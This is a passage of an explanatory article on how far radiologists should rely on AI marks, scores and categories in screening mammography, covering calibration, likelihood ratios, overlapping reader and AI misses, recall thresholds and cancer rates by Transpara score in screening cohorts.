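# How far clinicians should trust AI marks, cancer percentages and automatic categories on screening mammograms

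## How screening mammograms are read and what the AI shows the reader

Screening mammography uses X-rays to examine the breasts of women who have no breast symptoms, to find cancer early, when treatment works best. A trained clinician, usually a radiologist, studies the images and decides whether the woman needs further tests. Since the late 2010s, hospitals and screening programmes have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses the same images, marks suspicious areas and scores them. Usually a human reader sees this output and still makes the decision, so the result for the woman depends partly on how accurate the software is and partly on how much the reader relies on it. The reader may miss a cancer by relying too much on software that marked nothing, or dismiss a correct alert by relying on it too little.

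### The examination and the decision to recall

A standard screening examination consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal (CC) view is taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique (MLO) view is taken at an angle from the side. Two angles help because overlapping normal tissue can look like a lump, or hide one, in a single view. AI programs such as MammoScreen 2.0 take the same four views as input, according to a regulatory summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. Many clinics now use digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT, or 3D mammography), in which a computer reconstructs several low-dose images into slices about a millimetre thick. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI Offers Support to Clinical Breast Imaging Radiologists* reports that DBT makes up more than 95% of mammograms at one large American hospital. Readers there therefore have far more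 than four images to examine for each woman.

The reader's main decision is whether to recall the woman for further tests, usually extra X-ray views or an ultrasound scan. Only some recalled women go on to a biopsy. American readers record the decision on BI-RADS, the standard scale of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, and The Radiology Review describes it as the category for recalling a woman after a screening mammogram. The ACR's *BI-RADS v2025* (2025) divides it in two, for women who need more imaging and for women whose earlier mammograms the reader needs to see first. Category 1 (negative) and Category 2 (benign) both send the woman back to routine screening. Category 3 ("probably benign") covers findings with less than a 2% likelihood of malignancy, but a reader should assign it only after tests beyond the screening mammogram.

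Cancer is rare in screening. MammoScreen (2025) reports about 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in a set of 99,190 real examinations, and *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD* (Kshirsagar and Smith, 2024) uses an American average of 5.1 per 1,000 women. At the higher rate, a reader who reads 50 examinations a day sees a cancer about once every three or four days. Almost every decision not to recall is correct, whether or not the software prompted it, and the few wrong ones are discovered much later, often as interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one). Readers therefore get little early feedback on whether they were right to trust the software when it flagged nothing.

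In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. European programmes usually have two readers assess each one, which is called double reading. If the readers disagree, a further review called arbitration determines whether to recall the woman; in Sweden, this is a consensus discussion. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) compare double reading with single reading.

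AI is starting to change double reading. According to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, AI can replace the second radiologist in countries that require two. In Germany, the epidemiologist Alexander Katalinic thinks programmes that use AI can justifiably give up human double reading, AuntMinnieEurope reports. Italian screening specialists have drafted guidance that goes beyond placing AI alongside two independent radiologists, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*. The workflow matters when deciding how much weight to give the AI, because an American radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion usually has no colleague to catch the mistake. Where AI replaces one of two readers, cases in which its result differs from the remaining reader's can go to arbitrators, who then have to decide how much the AI's result counts.

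### Marks, scores and categories

Commercial programs show some combination of marks, scores and categories. An AI mark is a box, outline or heatmap on a suspicious area. A region score rates one marked area, and an examination score rates the whole set of images. The program shows a mark or flags the examination when the relevant score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the program wrongly flags fewer women but misses more cancers. In a test of the program Transpara on 5,730 two-dimensional examinations, which Innolitics summarises from the regulatory filing, the program detected 97.4% of cancers at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 30% of women without cancer. At a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged 3% and detected 80.8% of cancers.

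Region scores come in several forms. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from the South Korean company Lunit, lays a heatmap over suspicious areas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a new version in April 2026, and the FDA (2026) summary describes an "abnormality score" for each breast. Lunit (2026) says on its product page that each lesion gets a score from 0 to 100, which expresses the AI's confidence, not the severity of the disease. The scale is not linear, so a score of 90 does not mean three times as much suspicion as a score of 30. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each marked region from 1 to 100. Saige-Dx, from the American company DeepHealth, draws boxes and gives each one a "Suspicion Level" instead of a number, according to the FDA (2026) summary of that product.

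ProFound Detection, from the American company iCAD, gives each mark a "Certainty of Finding" and each examination a "Case Score", both from 0% to 100%, according to the FDA summary of its fourth version. Sample images in the brochure for an earlier version, iCAD's *ProFound AI* (2023), carry labels such as 97% and 43%. iCAD's *Cancer Detection* page describes the scores as a relative level of suspicion and warns against using them clinically as a probability of cancer. A 43% label therefore doesn't mean that 43 of every 100 such findings are cancer. Hospitals may be less careful with the wording. Johns Hopkins Medicine, which has used software from an unnamed and possibly different vendor since March 2024, calls the number on each finding a "probability of malignancy score".

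Examination scores summarise the result as one value per woman. Transpara offers a scale from 1 to 10 or three categories (low, intermediate and elevated). ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara Detection* page now presents the three categories and puts 70% or more of screening examinations in the low one. MammoScreen, from the French company Therapixel, also uses a scale from 1 to 10. In its fourth version, the highest-scoring finding determines the score of the breast and of the examination, according to the FDA (2025) summary. Scores of 1 to 4 appear in green (low suspicion), 5 and 6 in yellow (indeterminate) and 7 to 10 in red (high suspicion). MammoScreen's page for patients, *Knowledge is the key to your health*, describes a 5 or 6 as a "questionable" area.

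Hologic's Genius AI Detection uses the highest lesion score as the case score, so an examination without marks gets 0. ProFound scores every examination, even if it marks nothing, so a reader can see a percentage beside an unmarked image.

A reader who sees no marks on an image cannot tell from the image alone whether the program detected nothing or detected something and discounted it. Lunit leaves visible but unsuspicious lesions unmarked. MammoScreen displays only findings that score 5 or more. An examination score of 1 means that it found no lesion, while 2, 3 or 4 means that it found something and rated it as low in suspicion. Transpara shows no marks on examinations in its low category.

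This helps explain why none of the commercial product descriptions above includes a separate "benign" label. Research classifiers often separate normal, benign and malignant images, because public collections of mammograms carry those labels. The difference between normal and benign hardly matters for the screening decision, because a woman with an ordinary cyst and a woman with nothing to see both return to routine screening, as under BI-RADS Categories 1 and 2. A benign label may still save the reader some time in explaining a visible lump. But an AI that labels a cancer benign may contribute to a missed diagnosis, while the same label on a normal breast does no harm.

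An "uncertain" category gives no AI verdict for either recall or routine screening, so human readers must decide. The middle bands in commercial software, MammoScreen's yellow and Transpara's intermediate, are similar but still indicate a level of suspicion. Some commercial software also helps report normal mammograms. MammoScreen's *How it Works* describes a function that fills in an entire report, but only after the radiologist selects a negative BI-RADS category.

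### When the reader sees the output, and what it leaves out

The FDA's rule for this class of software, which Innolitics reproduces, states that the device does not replace the clinician's full review or judgement and requires makers to explain in the labelling how users should interpret the output. The products are used at different points in the reading. The FDA cleared Lunit INSIGHT MMG for viewing after the physician has completed an initial read. Readers may consult Transpara before, during or after their own look at the images, and the makers of MammoScreen, ProFound and Saige-Dx intend their output for use during the reading. A reader who sees the marks first has not yet formed an independent opinion to compare them with.

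Readers also have information that the software may lack. When Johns Hopkins Medicine introduced its program in 2024, it said one reason for caution was that the software did not compare the examination with earlier mammograms, or one breast with the other, whereas a radiologist can see that a lesion has stayed the same for years. MammoScreen 4, ProFound Detection V4.0 and the 2026 version of Saige-Dx can now process earlier examinations. In iCAD's own test of 952 cases, adding earlier images modestly raised the share of cancer-free cases that ProFound classified correctly, from 58.6% to 62.1%, while it still detected 90.0% of the cancers. Readers may still have reason to depart from a score because of family history or anything the woman has told the staff.

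### Trust, reliance and the ways to go wrong

*From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a psychological state, roughly the willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. Reliance is what the reader does with a particular mark or score. The two do not always match. A radiologist may think poorly of the software and still recall a woman because ignoring a mark feels risky, and another may praise it in an interview but barely glance at it on a busy morning. Interviews and questionnaires measure trust, but researchers have to observe decisions to measure reliance.

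The AI is either right or wrong, and the reader either follows or overrules it, so each decision falls into one of four cases. What happens to the woman also depends on whether she has cancer.

| What the AI does | Reader follows | Reader overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Right: marks a cancer | Recall, and tests find the cancer | Cancer missed despite a correct alert |
| Right: shows no mark, and there is no cancer | Routine screening | Needless recall |
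| Wrong: shows no mark on a cancer | Cancer missed (omission error) | Recall, and tests find the cancer |
| Wrong: marks something harmless | Needless recall (commission error) | Routine screening |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, against the other evidence available. It can lead to errors of omission, in which the reader misses a cancer because the AI did not mark it, and errors of commission, in which the reader recalls a patient because the AI marked something harmless. Under-reliance is the opposite fault, giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, and its most serious result is a cancer missed despite a correct alert. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the AI when it is more likely to be right and overruling it when it is more likely to be wrong.

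Kshirsagar and Smith, who work for the manufacturer Hologic, warn that a harmless area can receive a high score and that a case containing cancer may carry no mark. MammoScreen's figures allow a rough estimate of how often each happens. Of 10,000 women screened, about 60 have cancer. The program displays a mark for about 55 of them and for about 2,300 women who do not have cancer. It displays nothing for the remaining 5 women with cancer, whose examinations are among more than 7,600 without marks.

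A reader who recalled every woman with a mark would therefore call back nearly a quarter of everyone screened. Even a reader who thinks highly of the software has to overrule it about 40 times for each cancer it marks. Acting only on red scores would cut the false alarms to about 275, but about 26 of the 60 cancers would not have a red score. A reader who agrees with few of the marks is therefore not necessarily relying on the software too little, because that depends on which marks the reader dismisses.

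Agreement between the reader and the AI also does not show that the AI changed the decision. A reader who recalls a woman whose cancer the AI marked may have spotted it unaided. If the AI leaves a cancer unmarked and the reader misses it, the reader might have missed it without the software too, and some cancers do not show on a mammogram at all. To show that the AI made a difference, a study needs a comparison, such as the same reader's opinion before the output appeared or the performance of similar readers who never saw it.

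## What a cancer percentage means and how much weight it deserves

A program can rank mammograms very well and still attach misleading percentages to them. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes many disappointments with AI in radiology to confusing a good ranking with an accurate probability. Even an accurate percentage doesn't settle what to do, because the reader has also formed an opinion from the images.

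### Ranking women and estimating their risk

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cancers above non-cancers. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is a separate property. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) defines it as the match, on average, between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

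An invented program that scores 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, shows how far apart the two can be:

| Score shown | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 60% | 94 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 900 | 0 | 0% |

Every woman with cancer scores higher than every woman without it, so the AUC is 1. But the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. None of the 94 women with a score of 60% has cancer, and the average score is 33%, although only 0.6% of the group have cancer. Conversely, a program that gave all 1,000 women a score of 0.6% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which women have cancer.

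The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a manufacturer halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, so readers cannot learn what a label of 43% means from a study that reports only the AUC.

Because of how developers train mammography programs, the scores often aren't probabilities. Cancers are rare in ordinary screening images, so developers often train a network on a richer mix to give it enough examples. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a program to dismiss clearly negative mammograms, using balanced batches of images. Balancing changed the proportion of cancers in the training data, so they treated the program's outputs as scores, not probabilities. They also note that modern neural networks are often overconfident.

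The word "calibrated" can mislead. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* describes the 1-to-10 score of an early Transpara version as calibrated because each value covers about 10% of normal examinations. A score of 10 puts a woman in roughly the top tenth of a screening population for suspicion, and most women in that tenth do not have cancer.

Thresholds don't indicate the probability of cancer either. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, counted a Lunit score above 10 as positive because that threshold had given about 90% sensitivity in the system's tuning data. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold of 40 for the same product, at which its specificity matched that of the average screening radiologist. Both choices are defensible, but neither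 means that a woman whose score is at the threshold has a 10% or 40% chance of cancer.

Researchers, too, sometimes treat an AI score as a probability of cancer. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* raised the radiologist's BI-RADS category by one step if Lunit's score was above 2%, because BI-RADS advises considering biopsy once the probability of malignancy reaches 2%. This is valid only if a Lunit score of 2% means a 2% probability of malignancy, but Lunit describes its scale as a non-linear measure of confidence.

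Some designers have a good reason for not showing the probability. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an eye-screening program whose developers calibrated its probabilities, then rescaled them so that the referral threshold appeared as 0.5. They thought clinicians would find it odd to see a referral recommended at a probability of 10%. Recommendations would seem odder still in breast screening, where it can make sense to recall a woman whose chance of cancer is only a few per cent.

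### Checking the percentages and correcting them

A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, shows how far scores depart from observed frequencies. Researchers group the cases into bins by score and plot, for each bin, the share of cases that turned out to be cancer against the average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the scores are too high. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) uses such a curve to assess an AI that looks for cancer on tissue slides.

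Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the score and the observed share, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. In the invented table above, the gaps are 10, 60 and 30 percentage points, and the ECE is about 33 points.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak reassurance in screening, because nearly all the women are healthy and have low scores. Suppose 100 women out of 10,000 receive high scores that overstate their risk by 30 points, and the other 9,900 scores are exactly right. The ECE is then only 0.3 points, even though the scores are wrong for the women a reader might recall. A reader would learn more from the reliability diagram, especially its upper end, with error bars that show how few cancers each point is based on.

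Researchers also describe miscalibration with a fitted line. They convert each predicted probability *p* to log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and fit

log-odds of the observed outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the prediction.

*Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* explains that a slope *b* below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too bunched together. For example, if the intercept *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, a displayed 90% corresponds to an actual probability of 75%. The researchers then fix the slope at 1 and fit *a* again to see whether the predictions are too low or too high overall.

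The same kind of line can correct the scores. In Platt scaling, researchers take examinations whose outcomes they know, fit a logistic curve to them, and use it to convert each score into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × score)).

Isotonic regression does not prescribe the shape of the curve. It requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises, and it averages neighbouring groups of cases until that is true. This makes it more flexible, but it can follow chance patterns when there are few cancers to fit. Neither method improves the ranking in any useful way, so recalibrating a program doesn't make it find cancers it would otherwise rank too low. (Conformal prediction takes another route and gives a set of possible answers with a controlled error rate.)

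A correction also has to work on new patients. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) used logistic recalibration to turn a rank-based breast cancer risk score into a five-year probability in one group of patients, then applied the fitted curve unchanged to a second group. Without a step like this, good calibration may only show that the curve fits the patients used to fit it.

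Populations and equipment change too. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. The AI ranked women as well as it had on the older examinations, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But the team had chosen the threshold using data from 2016, and by 2023 the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. A reader who had learned from the older data how much weight to give a flag would have given the new ones too much.

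### The same mark in screening and in a test set

The value of a mark also depends on how common cancer is among the women examined. A hypothetical program flags 85% of cancers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy women unflagged (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 women in ordinary screening and for 1,000 examinations in an enriched test set, where half the women have cancer.

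| | Ordinary screening | Test set, half cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 6 | 500 |
| Cancers flagged | 5.1 | 425 |
| Healthy women flagged | 99.4 | 50 |
| Share of flagged women with cancer (PPV) | about 4.9% | about 89% |
| Share of unflagged women with cancer | about 0.1% | about 14% |

The program is equally accurate in both columns. But only 1 flag in 20 is correct in screening, compared with almost 9 in 10 in the test set, because screening includes so many healthy women who can be flagged by mistake.

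Readers are therefore sensible to follow nearly every flag in the test set, but doing so in the clinic would mean recalling about a tenth of all women. A woman without a flag has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer in screening, compared with 1 in 7 in the test set.

Milder enrichment also raises PPV. In the public RSNA collection, one of two that Shafie and colleagues used to test their program, 4.1% of examinations contain cancer. The invented program would have a PPV of about 27% there, more than five times its PPV in screening.

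### Combining the AI's evidence with the reader's

An ideal reader starts with how common cancer is and then adjusts for each piece of evidence. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, the odds are 6 to 994, or about 1 to 166.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result should move those odds. It is the probability of the result in a woman with cancer divided by its probability in a woman without cancer. The invented program flags 85% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8.5. It leaves 15% of cancers and 90% of healthy women unflagged, so the absence of a flag has a ratio of about 0.17. The ideal reader multiplies:

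odds of cancer = prior odds × AI's likelihood ratio × reader's likelihood ratio.

The example can also include a hypothetical reader who, working alone, suspects cancer in 80% of women who have it and 5% of women who don't. The reader's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 16, and finding nothing suspicious has a ratio of about 0.21.

If the AI flags an examination and the reader sees nothing, the odds of cancer are 6/994 × 8.5 × 0.21, a probability of about 1.1%, compared with 4.9% based on the flag alone. If the AI flags nothing and the reader is suspicious, the probability is about 1.6%, compared with 8.8% based on the reader's suspicion alone.

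These figures treat every AI flag and every reader's suspicion as equally strong, but in practice their strength varies a great deal. A mass with spiky edges might have a likelihood ratio of 200 for the reader who sees it, which would put the probability of cancer at about 55%. If the AI has not marked the mass, the probability falls to about 17%, and the reader should still recall the woman. Similarly, a high AI score with a likelihood ratio of 100 would leave an 11% probability of cancer even if the reader saw nothing. The weight an AI result deserves therefore depends on the score as well as on whether there is a mark. Studies of screening cohorts have measured how much cancer each band of scores contains.

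Agreement between a human and an AI can indicate a much higher probability of disease than either opinion alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people, where the human and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% probability of disease, while two independent flags mean 83.1%.

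Radiologists do not seem to combine evidence in this way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On a scale where an ideal reader gives each source a weight of 1, the radiologists gave their own reading an estimated 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. At that weight, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8.5 shifts a radiologist's estimate of disease only as much as a flag with a ratio of 1.7 should. On average, the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate.

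*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds, in experiments on how people update their beliefs, that they give AI advice too little weight. Neither study used mammograms, and in the chest X-ray study a panel of five specialists decided what counted as correct, so the figure of 0.26 may not apply to breast screening. But the chest X-ray study does show that radiologists can under-use an AI even after seeing its performance figures and fifty worked examples.

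### When the reader and the AI miss the same cancers

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the AI's errors are independent of the reader's. Among women with cancer, the AI would have to be just as likely to miss the cancers the reader misses as the ones the reader finds. That is implausible because both use the same X-ray images, and a small cancer behind dense tissue is hard for either to detect.

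Jung and colleagues ran Lunit's software on mammograms from 454 women who had already had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other, and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports. Both found 205 of the cancers, the AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. If the AI and the radiologists had missed cancers independently of each other, both would have missed only about 85.

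The AI detected 84% of the cancers that radiologists had found on the mammogram and 31% of those they had missed, and it flagged 6.2% of women without a new cancer. Across all the cancers, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 9.7. When the radiologists had seen nothing on the mammogram, the ratio was only about 5, assuming a similar false-alarm rate. Most women in the study had dense breasts, and some of their cancers were visible only on ultrasound or MRI, so the cancers detected by AI and by radiologists may overlap less in routine screening.

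Screening data show the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI flagged 91.3% of screen-detected cancers but only 25.0% of interval cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI gave its top score to 92.7% of screen-detected cancers and 40.0% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening, so these gaps overstate the AI's failures. Still, a sensitivity above 90% for cancers that readers had already found is weak evidence of how well the AI detects the ones they overlook.

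The overlap is only partial, though. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that only the AI or only the human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with the AI, the new arrangement found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found.

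The next table uses the same invented program and reader to show what happens when the AI and the reader miss some of the same cancers. In the last column, the AI still finds 85% of all cancers but misses half of those the reader misses. The AI's false alarms remain independent of the reader's in every column.

| AI | Reader | Women per 1,000 | Chance of cancer, independent misses | Chance of cancer, overlapping misses |
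|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Suspicious | 9 | 45% | 48% |
| Flags | Sees nothing | 95 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Does not flag | Suspicious | 45 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Does not flag | Sees nothing | 850 | 0.02% | 0.07% |

If the AI and the reader tend to miss the same cancers, a woman whose image is flagged by the AI but looks clear to the reader has a 0.6% risk, the same as before anyone looked. When neither finds anything, the remaining risk is more than three times the result of simple multiplication. When the reader notices something the AI doesn't flag, the missing flag is also stronger evidence against cancer, because in this version the AI finds 94% of the cancers the reader finds. If the AI and the reader also tend to suspect the same harmless lumps, the chance of cancer when both are suspicious will be lower than in the table.

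The correct calculation uses a likelihood ratio that takes the reader's finding into account. When the reader sees nothing, the ratio is how often the AI flags cancers that this reader misses, divided by how often it flags healthy women whom this reader clears. Hardly any reader has these numbers. Pesapane advises radiologists to write down every disagreement with the AI, and a department that linked those notes to later diagnoses could begin to estimate these numbers. This would be slow, because at the invented rates a department that reads 10,000 examinations a year would collect only 6 to 10 cancers a year that the AI flagged and the reader missed.

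Amin and colleagues describe the overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. When that share is high, even a very accurate AI adds little. It can make decisions worse if the human treats its agreement as fresh confirmation, because the same evidence then counts twice. Agarwal and colleagues also found signs of this error. In the model that best fitted their data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

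This combination helps explain why AI assistance did not improve average accuracy in that experiment. According to the analysis, a reader who only underweights good advice still benefits from it, but one who also ignores the overlap can revise an assessment in the wrong direction. The radiologists did worse with the AI than without it when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more would correct only one of the two mistakes.

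### How costs set the point at which to recall

Whether to recall a woman with a 1.1% or 1.6% probability of cancer depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the reader should recall a woman when her odds of cancer exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the recall threshold is a probability of 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

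If misses are independent, a reader who accepts the 2% threshold should return the woman to routine screening in both kinds of disagreement in the table, while a reader who accepts the 1% threshold should recall her in both. Two clinicians can therefore give the AI the right weight and still treat the same mark differently. An observer who saw one of them dismiss the mark could not call that under-reliance without knowing how bad that clinician considered a missed cancer.

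van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, measured this trade-off in the Netherlands. During ordinary reading sessions, 21 radiologists also rated their suspicion on a sliding scale from −100 to 100. The scale was called a "Probability-of-Malignancy" score, but the researchers used it only to rank examinations, so human ratings need the same caution as AI scores. Individual readers judged 2.26% of examinations abnormal. The researchers predicted that raising this by half a percentage point would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, and that lowering it by the same amount would lose 0.27.

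Readers would have to flag about 36 more women to find one more cancer, and would miss one more cancer for every 18 or 19 fewer women they flagged. Readers who think the present level is right are treating a missed cancer as roughly 18 to 35 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the Dutch threshold somewhere between 3% and 5%. Other countries have settled on different levels. Van der Waal and colleagues cite American studies that put the best recall rate at 12–14%, 7–9% or 3–4%.

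Choosing an AI threshold involves the same judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to find one cancer. A clinic that uses the manufacturer's default makes this judgement too, even if no one states it.

### Measuring whether readers rely on the AI well

To measure calibrated reliance, researchers need three things for each case: the reader's opinion before seeing the AI's result, the AI's result, and the reader's final decision. They also need to know who has cancer. The informative cases are those in which the reader and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates:

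- **Relative AI reliance.** Of the cases in which the reader was wrong and the AI was right, this is the share in which the reader switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance.** Of the cases in which the reader was right and the AI was wrong, this is the share in which the reader kept the correct answer.

Suppose a reader is initially wrong and the AI right in 40 cases, and the reader switches to the AI's answer in 24 of them. The reader's relative AI reliance is 60%. If the reader is initially right and the AI wrong in another 20 cases, and the reader keeps the original answer in 15, relative self-reliance is 75%. A reader who always copied the AI would have 100% relative AI reliance and 0% relative self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance indicates automation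 bias.

How often the reader's final decision matches the AI's result is much easier to count, but it means very little in screening because both clear most healthy women. The invented reader and program above would agree on about 86% of examinations even if the reader never opened the AI's output. The switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the reader moves to the AI's answer, leaves out the examinations where they already agreed. But it counts a switch from right to wrong the same as a switch from wrong to right. In the example with independent misses, about 99% of the women whom the AI flags and the reader would clear are healthy, so a good reader should rarely switch to recall.

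*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes *weight of advice*, a measure of how far people move their answer towards the AI's on a continuous scale. A reader who starts at 10%, sees an AI figure of 50% and ends at 20% has moved a quarter of the way. This measure can mislead with mammography software, because a reader who barely reacts to an uncalibrated 50% may be right.

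*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. About half used a traditional definition of over-reliance, which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong AI advice, even if the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. Most of the experiments asked for an opinion before showing the advice, but this may make people look more carefully than they would if the marks were already on the screen, as they often are in the clinic. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to radiologists.

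In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists as a group gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but their questionnaire answers did not reveal this under-reliance. Only 16% thought the AI inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them.

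The two rates also have a weakness, because they are based on how each decision turned out. A reader who dismisses a weak mark on the mammogram of a woman with a 1% chance of cancer may have made a reasonable choice even if she turns out to have cancer. Researchers can partly allow for this by calculating the rates separately for women with and without cancer, since a missed cancer and a needless recall have very different consequences.

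Studying cancers that the reader misses and the AI flags requires a very large number of examinations. With the invented reader and program, only about one woman in 1,000 has such a cancer, assuming the reader and the AI miss cancers independently. A study would need nearly 100,000 examinations to find 100 of these cases, and more if the two tend to miss the same cancers. Researchers therefore usually use enriched test sets, where a mark deserves far more weight than it does in the clinic.

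## What the scores have meant in screening cohorts

To learn what a score or category means, researchers run a program on past screening examinations and count how many women at each level turned out to have cancer. The readers usually had not seen the program's output, so the counts describe the program alone. Most of the detailed counts come from studies of Transpara.

### Cancer rates by category and score

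Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran Transpara 1.7.1 on 26,693 two-dimensional (2D) and 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations. The program rated 58.2% of the 2D and 68.1% of the tomosynthesis examinations as low risk (Hall, *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2025). The team used a state cancer registry to find diagnoses within a year of screening (Imaging Technology News, *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates*, 2025). For the 2D examinations, the published sensitivities and false-positive counts imply about 165 cancers, enough to estimate a rate for each category.

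Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine used a closely related version, 1.7.4-A, on 24,520 tomosynthesis examinations in 2024 and 2025. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* states the rates. The Johns Hopkins radiologists saw the AI's output as they read, and the figures include only cancers detected by screening.

| Transpara category | UCLA, 2D: share of women | UCLA: cancers per 1,000 | Johns Hopkins, 3D: share of women | Johns Hopkins: cancers per 1,000 |
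|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58.2% | about 0.6 | 61.3% | 0.5 |
| Intermediate | 27.8% | about 4.4 | 34.9% | 8.4 |
| Elevated | 14.0% | about 33 | 3.8% | 98 |
| All women | 100% | about 6.2 | 100% | 7.0 |

In both places, women in the low category had less than an eighth of the average cancer rate. This is more useful than the category's negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.9% at UCLA, because a program that called every woman low risk would have had an NPV of about 99.4%. Chen and colleagues think radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result, but only with annual screening. In countries that screen every two or three years, a missed cancer has longer to grow.

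An "Elevated" result meant a 1 in 30 chance of cancer at UCLA and a 1 in 10 chance at Johns Hopkins, where the program assigned that category to a much smaller share of mammograms. The two groups differed in image type, software version and follow-up, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. A radiologist moving between the two hospitals would still have to interpret the category differently.

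At UCLA, women in the intermediate category were slightly less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened. The category is easy to misread because the marks on these examinations can have alarming scores. In version 1.7.1, the manufacturer counts region scores of 43 to 74 as intermediate, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*. If the highest region score on a screening examination is 60, the woman's chance of cancer is probably below 1%.

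Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, provide finer detail. They ran Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations and counted cancers diagnosed over the next two years. These are the results for version 2.1:

| Examination score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
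|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 80,483 | 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 13,075 | 10 | 17 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 11,546 | 28 | 27 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 12,605 | 689 | 89 | 62 |

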